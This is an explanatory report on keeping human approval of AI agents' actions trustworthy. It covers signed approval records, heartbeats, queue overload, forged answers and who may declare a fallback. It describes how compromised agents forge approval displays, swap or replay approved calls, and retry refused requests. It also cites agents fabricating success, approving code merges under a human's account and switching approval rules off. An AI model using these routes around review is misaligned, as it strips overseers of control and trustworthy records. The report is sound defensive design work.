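*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation can govern every agent, several organisations can share an environment under agreed rules, and on the open internet there may be no central authority. The less governance the agents' owners share, the fewer controls any one of them can apply alone, and only an organisation that governs every agent has anything like a controller's authority.

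Outside companies therefore must be able to withdraw the agent's access themselves. The payment processor should be able to lock out the shop's agent at 2:10 without waking anybody at the shop or locking out its staff. This works only if the agent has its own credential instead of borrowing the engineer's. It is still a partial remedy, because no single company sees every action in a harmful combination.

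Regulators can't easily fill the gap. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act struggles with agents partly because responsibility is spread among the companies that develop and deploy them. They also argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to monitor agents effectively or intervene in their actions.

Clearing the way is easier inside one company than between companies. When the shop's agent goes silent, the gateway can lock the checkout service so that no other tool changes it meanwhile. Gosmar and colleagues also expect the software that assigns work to send it elsewhere when an agent is in trouble. But each deployment has its own status server, and their draft doesn't cover combining these servers. The payment processor would learn about the silence only if the shop had arranged another way to tell it.

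### Where software has the advantage

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a software agent can often stop with almost no harm. If the shop's agent is compressing old log files at 2:00, nobody is worse off if it waits until 7:00. Pausing is harmful when customers need the work done, as with the broken checkout, or when the agent stops halfway through a task. Moving half the customer records to a new database and then pausing could be worse than either finishing or never starting.

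The gateway can also block an action, provided the agent has no way around it, whereas a controller who sees an aircraft leave its route on radar can't hold it back. Engineers can also undo some software actions, for example by rolling back a faulty update or restoring a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall customer data that a stranger has already copied.

Physical vehicles can also be hard to follow. A small drone can fly too low for radar, and a pilot can switch off a transponder. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 flew on for hours in 2014 after its transponder stopped transmitting.

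Sometimes the tracking system itself fails. In 2025, controllers in Philadelphia guided flights in and out of Newark airport in New Jersey, using radar data sent over telecommunications lines from a processing system in New York (FAA, 2025). On 28 April the main line failed, and an FAA official later told a Senate panel that the backup "did not kick in", according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). For about 90 seconds the controllers were "unable to see, hear, or talk to" the aircraft, their union said in Fox News' *Air traffic controllers react to FAA tech outage affecting Newark Airport*. The aviation news service AIN (2025) traced the outage to a burnt copper wire. On 9 May, the main and backup equipment both failed, again for about 90 seconds. The effects lasted much longer than the outages because some controllers took time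 off to recover from the stress and the FAA couldn't quickly replace them.

According to AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*, by July 2025 the FAA had moved the service to new fibre-optic connections on two separate paths and added a temporary satellite backup. But another failure followed on 21 September 2026, when the main circuit broke and the FAA discovered that construction workers had cut the backup fibre line. Controllers had no radar or communications for hours, and no commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. until after 5:20 p.m., according to *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems* (Funk, 2026).

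The procedure for pilots is poorly suited to these outages. In *The problem with lost com procedures*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, airline pilot Chip Wright points out that the FAA wrote it for one aircraft with a broken radio. When a ground facility goes silent, dozens of pilots lose contact at once, and several may have the same estimated arrival time for the same point. They could all follow the rule correctly and arrive there at the same time. When Wright was flying to Newark during the April outage, the airline's dispatcher said to divert to Indianapolis, then to continue to Newark, then to divert after all.

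Software agents have the same weakness. If the shop runs 20 agents through one approval service and the service fails, all 20 switch to their fallback at the same time. Two agents might then restart the shop's only two checkout servers in the same minute, one each. Either restart would be harmless alone, so the gateway has to make the agents take turns.

Approvals in aviation are also vulnerable to forgery. Hindustan Times' *Which US airports are hit by ground stops today?* reports that a US government watchdog warned, around the time of the September outage, that attackers could send aircraft false information about clearances. There is no sign that an attack caused the outage. A controller with working radar might notice an aircraft obeying a false clearance, but an outage like Newark's removes that check too.

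### The shop's agent after 2:00

The engineer's answers might stop arriving at 2:00, while the agent is clearing a disk and waiting for permission to restart the checkout service. Predictability is the most useful thing to borrow from aviation here. The shop can write a short plan in advance, under which the agent finishes clearing the current disk, restarts only the listed web servers and stops at 3:00. The second engineer and the shop's other automated tools should be able to look up the plan. A few standard plans would be easier to remember than a different one for every agent. The plan should also take effect at a recognisable point, such as the end of the current job, for the same reason the FAA's researchers had their drone turn at a named place.

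Announcing the failure also works for software agents, but the gateway should do it instead of the agent. Aviation relies on the pilot or the drone to send the code, and an agent under an attacker's control might not send one. The gateway can detect that no valid answer has come, raise the alarm, and send out the plan in a form that other tools can load automatically. The FAA study's two and four minutes don't apply here, because another program can load the plan in under a second, while an engineer who was asleep at 2:00 may need much longer than four minutes.

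The agent also needs a time limit, more than an aircraft does, because fuel doesn't limit how long it can run. Its credential for restarting servers can expire at 3:00, along with any sub-agents' credentials.

The pilot's permission to continue to the destination doesn't apply to the shop's agent. Nothing forces the agent to finish the night's work, and each action it takes without approval needs its own justification. The agent also shouldn't have a pilot's freedom to deviate from the rules in an emergency, because an attacker could fake the emergency. If a drone leaves its planned route, controllers move other aircraft away from it. Nobody can reliably do that for an agent, so the gateway should refuse any action outside the plan.

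The gateway can't do this at the payment processor if the agent signs in there directly. In that case, the agent could still change payment settings after 3:00 unless the shop had already asked the processor to end the agent's access at that time.

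## Making approvals hard to forge

The shop's gateway can't tell a spoofed approval from a real one unless the approval carries proof of who gave it and for which action. Security researchers have shown that a compromised agent can forge what an approval dialog displays, and Weng notes that the vendors they notified didn't treat this as a flaw to fix.

Weng calls the missing property consent integrity, which means that the action a person approves is the action that runs. It has four conditions.

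The display must describe the action accurately, so a trusted program outside the agent must write the description based on the action it intercepted. In the shop, that program is the gateway. It may include the agent's own explanation but must label it as untrusted.

An approval prompt has to include every fact about the action that matters for security, such as whether it destroys data, reads passwords or contacts an outside machine. Showing the literal command often isn't enough. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of 290 problem reports involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

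The agent must not be able to tamper with how the reviewer sees and approves its actions. An accurate description of an action doesn't help if the agent can cover it up or press the Approve button itself.

Finally, the approval has to cover one exact action, and the gateway must refuse any other action that arrives under it.

No program can describe every action faithfully, since some commands run compiled software whose behaviour is very hard to predict. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee. If the gateway can't classify an action, it must tell the reviewer that the action is "uninspectable" and never present it as safe.

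### From signed documents to agents

Consent integrity adapts a requirement for digital signatures called "what you see is what you sign", which Landrock and Pedersen discussed in a 1998 paper. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the document hasn't changed since. But the computer signs the document's bits, and the signer sees only one possible representation of them, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. Malicious software that controls the screen could show a contract for £100 while the computer signs one for £10,000.

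Josang and Alfayyadh conclude in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008) that signing on an ordinary computer is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely hard to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. Their remedy works directly only for plain text.

Payment regulators dealt with a narrower version of the problem. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a European Union regulation on payments, requires the payment company to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes.

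Weng argues that agents are a harder case than payments for two reasons. First, the agent normally writes the description of the action, and the agent may be the attacker. Second, people can read a payment's amount and payee directly, but a gateway may receive only a low-level command, possibly disguised, and must work out what it would do.

### One approval record

Suppose that at 2:00 the shop's agent is short of disk space and proposes to delete backups of the order database older than 90 days. The backup store has 102 nightly backups, aged 1 to 102 days. The gateway holds the call and builds an approval record.

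| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete backups | Keeps an approval for one kind of action from covering another |
| Target | Order database, main backup store | Keeps the agent from using the approval on a different store |
| Arguments | Older than 90 days | Fixes how much the action deletes |
| State of the target | 12 backups match; last night's backup passed its test | Lets the gateway notice if the situation changes |
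| Reviewer | On-call engineer, who has authority to delete backups | Rules out answers from people without that authority |
| Expiry | 2:10 | Limits how old the approval can be |
| One-time number | 58213907, chosen at random | Distinguishes this request from an identical one |

The gateway then calculates a digest of the whole record. A digest is a short fingerprint that a public formula produces from any text. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The widely used formula SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, and no publicly known method finds a second record with the same digest much faster than trying about 2²⁵⁶ records (a 78-digit number).

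The engineer reads and approves the record on a phone, which signs the digest with the engineer's private key. Before running anything, the gateway checks the signature, the time, the state of the backups and whether anyone has already used the one-time number.

Suppose a compromised agent changes 90 to 9 after the engineer approves. The new call would delete 93 backups instead of 12. Its digest might start with b7e0 where the approved one started with 41c9, so the engineer's signature doesn't match and the gateway rejects the call. This check doesn't require a rule about whether 9 is a dangerous number. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a gateway they built that also saves the call before asking for approval and later runs only the saved copy.

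The agent could instead send the approved call a second time. The call is unchanged, so the digest still matches, but the gateway rejects it because it has already marked the one-time number as used. The gateway has to check and mark the number in a single step before it runs the action, or two copies arriving at the same moment might both run. If the gateway crashes just after marking the number, the deletion doesn't happen and the engineer only has to approve it again.

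Many agent frameworks lack these protections by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and could test eight approval mechanisms for how firmly they tied an approval to its action. Three passed and one passed partly. In the other four, someone with access to the paused task, or another piece of software in the agent, could change what ran after the approval. In five mechanisms, an approval worked twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the task. Developers can add the missing checks. The researchers found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the payment protocol AP2 already tie approvals to exact actions.

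Two computers that check the same record also need to write it in exactly the same way, because "90" and "90.0" have different digests even though they mean the same to a person. Kodathala and colleagues found that, for three of five sample decimal numbers, Microsoft's toolkit would produce a different digest from one calculated in another programming language. Such a mismatch causes a needless refusal, not a false approval.

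### Keeping the record up to date

The gateway checks the target's state to catch stale consent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes two other ways an approval can go out of date before the action runs. The evidence behind it can expire, or a new version of a policy can replace the old one. If the engineer approves the deletion at 2:03 and last night's backup fails a second test at 2:04, the gateway should refuse, because the engineer relied on that backup being good. The record should include only facts that affect the decision. If it included the exact free disk space, which changes every few seconds, almost every approval would be invalid by the time it reached the gateway.

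Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, also include the chain of people and programs whose authority a call uses, and evidence of where the call came from. The engineer could use that evidence to tell whether the agent decided to delete backups after a disk alarm or after reading a web page. As with the logs, the gateway, not the agent, has to collect this evidence.

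The shop can calculate what share of requests would expire under a short time limit. At 30 requests an hour, under the queueing assumptions used earlier, the engineer takes an average of 6 minutes to answer, and the chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes is e^(−t/6). With a 10-minute limit, about 19% of requests expire. At 38 requests an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes and about 72% expire. Both percentages assume that the engineer takes requests in order and still spends time on the expired ones. A longer limit would keep many of those requests from expiring, but it would also give the backups more time to change, so the shop would depend more on the check of their state.

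### Ways to collect the answer

| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the agent's own window | Mistakes by an honest agent, if the reviewer notices them | A compromised agent can write the question and perhaps answer it |
| Separate device showing the gateway's record | False descriptions and answers from an agent that controls its own computer | Someone steals or hacks the device, or it has no signal |
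| Hardware key | Approval by someone who has only the reviewer's password | Most keys have no screen, so another machine decides what the reviewer sees |
| Two reviewers, each with a separate account and device | Approval through one stolen account or by one careless person | The same request misleads both, or one of them is asleep |

A reviewer can misread a truthful description under any of these methods.

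Using a separate device doesn't help much unless it shows the action. If a one-time code sent to the engineer's phone isn't tied to a particular call, the agent can use it for a different one. A bare "Approve?" notification has a similar weakness. For logins, *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2025) tested a partial fix with 65 people. The computer and the phone each show a code, and the user confirms only if the two match. This ties the notification to one request but doesn't tell the user what the request would do.

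Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, with both showing the same information. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated reviewer. The other three differed only because the phone version offered to approve similar actions in future. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, so the experiment couldn't test the phone's main advantage. A phone is worth the trouble if an intruder might control the agent's whole computer, or if the shop may later have to prove to someone else what the engineer approved.

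The researchers also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that their gateway runs a reviewed action only if the reviewer approved that exact action. The proof assumes that the reviewer decides from the gateway's description and ignores the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register its key, and that the approval page shows the same record that the phone signs. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

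The assumption about the approval page is the weak point of hardware keys. A hardware key is a small device that holds a private key and signs when its owner touches it. A stolen password doesn't reveal the private key, but the owner has to trust whatever screen describes what is being signed. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on Estonia's electronic ID cards, calls this "blind signing". An online service supplies a digest, and the cardholder signs it without being able to check which document it belongs to. A key with its own trusted screen would avoid this if the screen could fit every field that matters.

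A stolen reviewer account is harder to deal with because every check in the record can pass. If the approval page asks only for the engineer's password, an intruder who has it can approve an accurate record, once, before it expires. Requiring a signature from the engineer's phone stops this until the intruder uses the account to register another phone. In *Transaction Authorization Pitfalls*, an employee of the security firm Securing describes how thieves tricked his daughter into giving up her bank details and paired their own phone with her account, which let them authorise every payment and change her limits.

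Registering a new key should therefore be harder than approving an action. The shop could require a second member of staff to confirm the registration, then delay activating the key for a day. An engineer who loses a phone at 2:00 can't wait a day, so the shop should register a spare key in advance and lock it away.

Requiring two reviewers to sign the same digest defeats an intruder who has only one account. It prevents fewer mistakes than squaring one reviewer's error rate would predict, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle requests. Suppose half of all bad requests are obvious and a reviewer approves 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and a reviewer approves 80%. One reviewer then approves 42.5% of bad requests, and two reviewers both approve (0.05² + 0.80²)/2, or 32%, rather than the 18% that squaring 42.5% would give. The pair will also refuse more harmless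 requests than one person would, and take longer.

### When a reviewer misreads a true description

A truthful description helps only if the reviewer uses it. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as reviewers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's account and 98% when they saw the gateway's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

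In a separate test with simulated reviewers, one reviewer let 3% of attacks through when it compared the gateway's description with the task, and 54% when it saw the agent's account. Another reviewer believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown, so the gateway's description made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. It seems sensible for the shop to hide the explanation unless the engineer asks for it.

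Studies of real people are less encouraging. *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007) describes a Queensland University of Technology experiment in which people used a simulated bank. Each payment produced a text message containing the destination account number and a code to enter. Attacks that changed at least five digits of the account number succeeded 21% of the time, rising to 61% when only one digit was changed.

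Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices and tampered with the second payment. Most didn't verify their payments at all. Many were also misled into checking them against the false details on the computer's screen instead of the invoice. An engineer who checks the phone against the agent's chat window would make the same mistake.

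People who supervise agents do no better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measures how much a better display helps. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

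| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

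People who saw the exact arguments, which are all that a tamper-proof record strictly requires, still approved 43% of the unsafe requests. In two-thirds of those requests, the problem was visible only when considered alongside the agent's earlier steps. More information helped, but the gain from reorganising it could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. On-call engineers might do better with practice, or worse in the middle of the night.

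### What Weng's prototype caught

Careful reading takes time, so a gateway has to be selective about what it shows. Weng built a prototype that tries to work out a command's effects and lets it run without a prompt if it finds no danger and can clear the command as harmless. It relies heavily on a list of trusted tools to clear commands. It asks the reviewer about all other commands, and either names the danger or marks the command as uninspectable.

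Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by others. One was GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, from which Weng derived 1,330 commands. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of them and marked 792 as uninspectable. It silently passed the other 133 (10.0%), all of which used a trusted tool. Some of these were minor, including 85 that wrote to places such as temporary folders and eight that did harmless things such as creating a folder. Weng counts 21 as genuine failures of the analysis.

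The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal commands. The prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable and let only 4.1% run without a prompt. For 83.4% of the commands, the only reason they were uninspectable was that their tool wasn't on the list.

The "uninspectable" label appeared on 60% of the abuses and 87% of the normal commands, so it barely helps a reviewer judge whether a command is dangerous. Specific warnings are more useful because they appeared on 30% of the abuses and, judging from the published percentages, about 9% of the normal commands.

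Adding tools to the trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses pass silently, and removing tools would do the opposite. Better analysis can improve both figures somewhat. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the prototype to recognise more dangers. But Weng concludes that a program can't avoid the trade-off if it examines only the commands.

The tests also leave out much of what consent integrity requires. Weng assumed there was a way to force every action through the gateway and a protected path to the reviewer, but built neither. The tests involved no live agents or human reviewers. The prototype refused all three actions that Weng swapped after approval, and it let none of the 22 attacks Weng wrote pass silently. Weng puts little weight on this perfect score, because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set while letting common abuses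 through.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the protected display built for a web browser. The program reads details such as the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, shows them in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter, and checks the recipient and amount again as the form goes out. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without it, depending on the language model, and never with it. However, the tests used a simulated reviewer, so they provide little evidence about what a tired person would approve.

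The trade-off is worst for agents that can run any command. The shop could instead give its agent about twenty fixed operations, such as "delete backups older than a given age", and the gateway could describe each one exactly. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway works this way and rejects any argument it doesn't recognise. On 97 harmless benchmark tasks, it sent its simulated reviewers an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. But some night a repair will need a command outside the twenty, and the agent will have to wait for the engineer to run it.

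## Detecting that approval has failed

At 2:10 the shop's gateway has no answer to an approval request it sent at 2:00. The engineer may be working through earlier requests, the phone may be off, or the engineer may have refused and the refusal was lost. If a "yes" had arrived, someone other than the engineer might have sent it. These cases call for different responses, so the gateway needs evidence to tell them apart.

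| What happened | What the gateway has at 2:10 | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer refused | A signed "no" for this request | Nothing more is needed, because the channel works |
| The engineer is slow | No answer, but the phone confirmed receipt | The engineer is still answering other requests |
| The channel is dead | No answer and no receipt | A test request also gets no reply |
| Somebody forged the answer | A "yes" that may pass every check | The engineer, reached by another route, denies giving it |

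The harness has to report a refusal to the agent as a decision, not a fault. If refusals and outages both come back as "action failed", an agent built to retry failed calls will keep resubmitting the refused request until somebody approves it.

### Timeouts, receipts and heartbeats

A timeout limits how long the gateway waits before it treats an answer as missing. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval without timeouts as a common mistake, because an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewer is away. But a missed deadline doesn't show why the answer is missing. Under the queueing assumptions used earlier, about 19% of requests take longer than ten minutes on an ordinary night, so one missed ten-minute deadline is weak evidence that the approval channel has failed.

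Acknowledgements narrow down why an approval request has gone unanswered. The engineer's phone can automatically confirm, within seconds, that a request has arrived. If no acknowledgement comes, the fault probably lies between the gateway and the phone. If the acknowledgement comes but no answer follows, either the engineer hasn't answered or the answer was lost on its way back.

Receipts test the channel only when there is a request to send, whereas heartbeats also test it between requests. Under the Agent Status Protocol, the draft standard described earlier, the server marks an agent as unreachable after two and a half heartbeat intervals of silence. Gosmar and colleagues chose that multiple to tolerate one lost heartbeat and some variation in network delay. With a ten-second interval, if one heartbeat is lost, the next is due 20 seconds after the last one received and can arrive up to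 five seconds late. A server may use a different multiple of at least two.

Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random. An agent that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, and losing two in a row would cause almost one false alarm a day. Waiting three and a half intervals would cut that to about one every four months but delay detection of real failures by ten seconds. Real networks often lose messages in bursts, so the longer wait would prevent fewer false alarms than this estimate suggests.

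The protocol monitors agents but not approval channels. The server can flag an agent as stalled when its count of completed steps stops rising, but it sensibly exempts tasks that are waiting for approval. An agent with nothing else to do could therefore wait all night for a failed approval service and still look healthy. To detect a failed channel, the shop would need the approval service and the app on the engineer's phone to send heartbeats too.

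A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running and connected. The phone can keep sending heartbeats while the engineer sleeps. A program can also send them from a separate thread after its main work has frozen, so Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending them from the main loop. A heartbeat also doesn't show that answers are correct. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) makes the same point about cloud computing health checks, which can't distinguish a correct reply from a wrong one that arrives successfully.

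### Test requests with known answers

A test request checks more of the channel. It tests the connection if the phone app answers automatically, and also tests the engineer if the engineer has to answer. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known-bad cases into the stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. For example, the shop's gateway might send a request to delete every backup, including last night's. The gateway would mark the request as a test in its own records, so that nothing happens if the engineer approves it.

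If a test request is approved, either the engineer isn't reading the requests or somebody else is answering them. The test request should be obviously unsafe, because volunteers in the display experiment described earlier approved many subtly unsafe requests even when they had good information.

Tests also take the engineer's time. Four tests an hour would raise the load from 30 requests an hour to 34 and the average wait from 6 minutes to 10. Two an hour would raise the wait to 7.5 minutes, which is probably the longest the shop can accept.

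A test can also check the wrong thing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Checking that the approval page loads and concluding that the engineer is available would be the same kind of mistake. The project's operator learned to distrust passing tests and deliberately recreated failures to check that the tests caught them.

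### Why the last message is always in doubt

No number of acknowledgements can remove all doubt about whether a message arrived. Computer scientists explain this with the two generals' problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that B received it, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

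Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If any plan could, there would be one that needed the fewest delivered messages. In that plan, whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs the fewest. A plan with no messages also fails, because B would never hear about the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states the consequence as a theorem. If a plan never lets one general attack alone, neither general ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through.

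The shop has an easier problem because only the gateway has to act. Suppose the engineer approves a restart at 2:03 and the answer never reaches the gateway. The engineer thinks the restart is under way, but the gateway is still waiting. The phone should keep sending the answer until the gateway acknowledges it. Resending is safe because the approval's one-time number prevents a second restart.

If the acknowledgement is lost instead, the restart happens but the engineer doesn't know. The phone should therefore show "sent, not confirmed" until the acknowledgement arrives. Once the approval expires at 2:10, if the clocks agree, the restart has either begun or won't begin under that approval. To find out which, the engineer has to check the gateway's log or the service itself.

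A lost refusal does no harm if the gateway fails closed, because the gateway blocks the action whether it receives a refusal or no response. If the gateway fails open, a lost refusal lets the action proceed as if it had been approved.

The same limit applies to announcing a fallback. The gateway can tell the engineer that fallback rules are now in force, but it can't be certain that the engineer has received the message. If the fallback couldn't begin until both sides were certain of each other's agreement, it would never begin. One side must therefore be able to start it alone, and the rules must be safe while the other side is unaware. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies this idea to sub-agents, whose credentials stay valid only while the agent above them keeps proving that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the sub-agents lose their authority without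 anyone having to deliver a final message.

### Overload with every component working

An overloaded channel can pass all its connection tests. Suppose a fault spreads through the shop's servers at 2:00 and requests rise from 30 an hour to 120. The engineer still handles 40 an hour, or one every 1.5 minutes, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After *t* minutes it contains 80*t*/60 requests, and a new request will wait 2*t* minutes. A request that arrives at 2:05 finds about seven others waiting and takes ten minutes to reach the engineer. One that arrives at 2:30 finds 40 and takes an hour. Throughout, the gateway, the approval service and the phone are all working and pass their tests, and the engineer keeps answering requests at the usual rate. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout was a failure of this kind.

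A ten-minute limit on approvals makes this much worse. Requests that arrive after 2:05 expire before the engineer gets to them. If the engineer takes requests in order and doesn't skip the expired ones, every answer from about 2:15 onwards comes too late to use. The gateway can prevent this by removing requests that the engineer can no longer answer in time. The engineer can then answer up to 40 requests an hour before they expire, though the other 80 still expire.

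The backlog also outlasts its cause. If no requests expire and new ones fall back to 30 an hour at 2:30, the backlog of 40 shrinks by only ten an hour, and the engineer doesn't catch up until 6:30.

The gateway can detect the problem early by counting requests. Seven requests waiting at 2:05 imply a ten-minute delay, while the first request to miss the limit misses it at about 2:15. But under the same queueing assumptions, at least seven requests are waiting or under review about 13% of the time on an ordinary night, so the rate of new requests is a more reliable sign. At 120 requests an hour, ten arrive in an average five minutes. At 30 an hour, ten or more would arrive by chance in only about one five-minute period in 3,600.

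Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each request and the share of planted errors they catch. Review time and the share of errors caught matter because an engineer who stops reading can clear the queue in minutes. Average review time isn't enough by itself, because in the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), AI reduces the average human time per task but lengthens the average wait.

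*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that limiting a reviewer's workload protects the quality of review but doesn't limit the backlog. The limit does replace careless approval, which is a hidden failure, with a queue that people can see and manage.

### Signs of a false answer

A false answer to an approval request arrives on time, so heartbeats and queue counts don't reveal it. The shop has to look for answers that don't fit what the engineer was doing at the time.

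| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The approval matches no request the gateway sent | A software fault |
| The approval comes from an unexpected device | The engineer has switched to the spare |
| The answer comes faster than anyone could read the request | The engineer approved it out of habit |
| The phone has no record of an approval the gateway received | The phone hasn't uploaded its latest records |

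An approval without a matching request is the strongest of these signs, because it means something has gone wrong even if nobody is attacking. The gateway should refuse it automatically. Speed is much weaker evidence. A two-second approval is a reason to worry about the review, but it usually isn't a forgery. Developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported approving agents' actions without close review, and those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve agents' actions this way.

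Sometimes the approval record contains no sign that approval has failed. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines approvals at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting automatic updates by a bot. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. The company intended its agents to work this way, but an attacker with the same access would have left the same record. Manji could identify the agents' approvals only by matching them to commands in saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, and the transcripts didn't show whether Manji or an agent had made the decision.

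False alarms are a bigger problem when forgeries are rare. Suppose somebody forges one answer in 1,000, and a detector flags 90% of forged answers and 2% of genuine ones. The shop gets 240 answers in an eight-hour night, or about 10,000 in six weeks. Ten of those are forged, and the detector flags nine. It also flags about 200 of the 9,990 genuine answers, so only 9 of 209 alarms, or 4%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are forged, *d* the share of forged answers flagged and *f* the share of genuine answers flagged, the share of alarms that are real is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If half the answers were forged, as they might be in a test set, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

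Published tests of detectors for hijacked agents can understate the false alarm problem because they include too large a share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they set the share of attacks to 2%, a detector that scored well on a standard measure raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The share in real use may be far lower. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

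### Who may declare the fallback

The enforcement point or an authorised person should declare that approval has failed, never the agent alone. Otherwise, the agent could escape the approval requirement by declaring a failure itself. An attacker controlling the agent could exploit this, and Steinder and Franke warn that even without an attacker, agents under pressure can fabricate success or hide evidence of failure. The agent may still report a problem, which the gateway should treat as a reason to run its own tests. The agent may also stop working at any time, since stopping gives it no extra freedom.

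Gosmar and colleagues build a similar order of authority into their protocol. Only the server can mark an agent as unreachable or stalled. An operator can clear a restriction that an automated guardrail has placed on an agent, but the guardrail can't clear one placed by an operator, and the agent can't clear either. The agent also mustn't hold credentials that could change the gateway's settings. At Bashi AI, agents could both approve changes under the approval rule and switch the rule off. From 29 September to 1 October, they switched it off around individual merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure.

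The main argument for letting the gateway declare a fallback automatically is speed. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay in withdrawing access could allow about 6,000 unauthorised calls. The person who would otherwise decide may also be unreachable. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway cut off agents as soon as they used a planted credential. It caught three attacking agents within a minute after they received the bait and refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access.

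But in another run, the same rule cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key and used the planted one anyway. If the shop's detector flags 2% of genuine answers at random, the night's 240 answers will set off at least one false alarm on 99% of nights. When false alarms cluster, fewer nights have one, but the difference is small. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor with a nominal 5% flag rate per call raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes, against the 69% expected if flags were independent. The paper proposes setting a stricter threshold for halting an agent than for sending one call to review, or requiring two detectors to agree. An attacker may also trigger an automatic fallback on purpose.

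Automation is much easier to justify for a disrupted channel than for a suspected forgery. The gateway can measure silence and a growing queue, so it should declare a disruption by itself once they pass limits set by people. When it suspects a forgery, it should automatically hold that approval and any others that haven't run yet, then page a person through a separate route to decide what else to do. A needless hold delays work by a few minutes and is easy to reverse, but a needless fallback changes the rules for the whole night.

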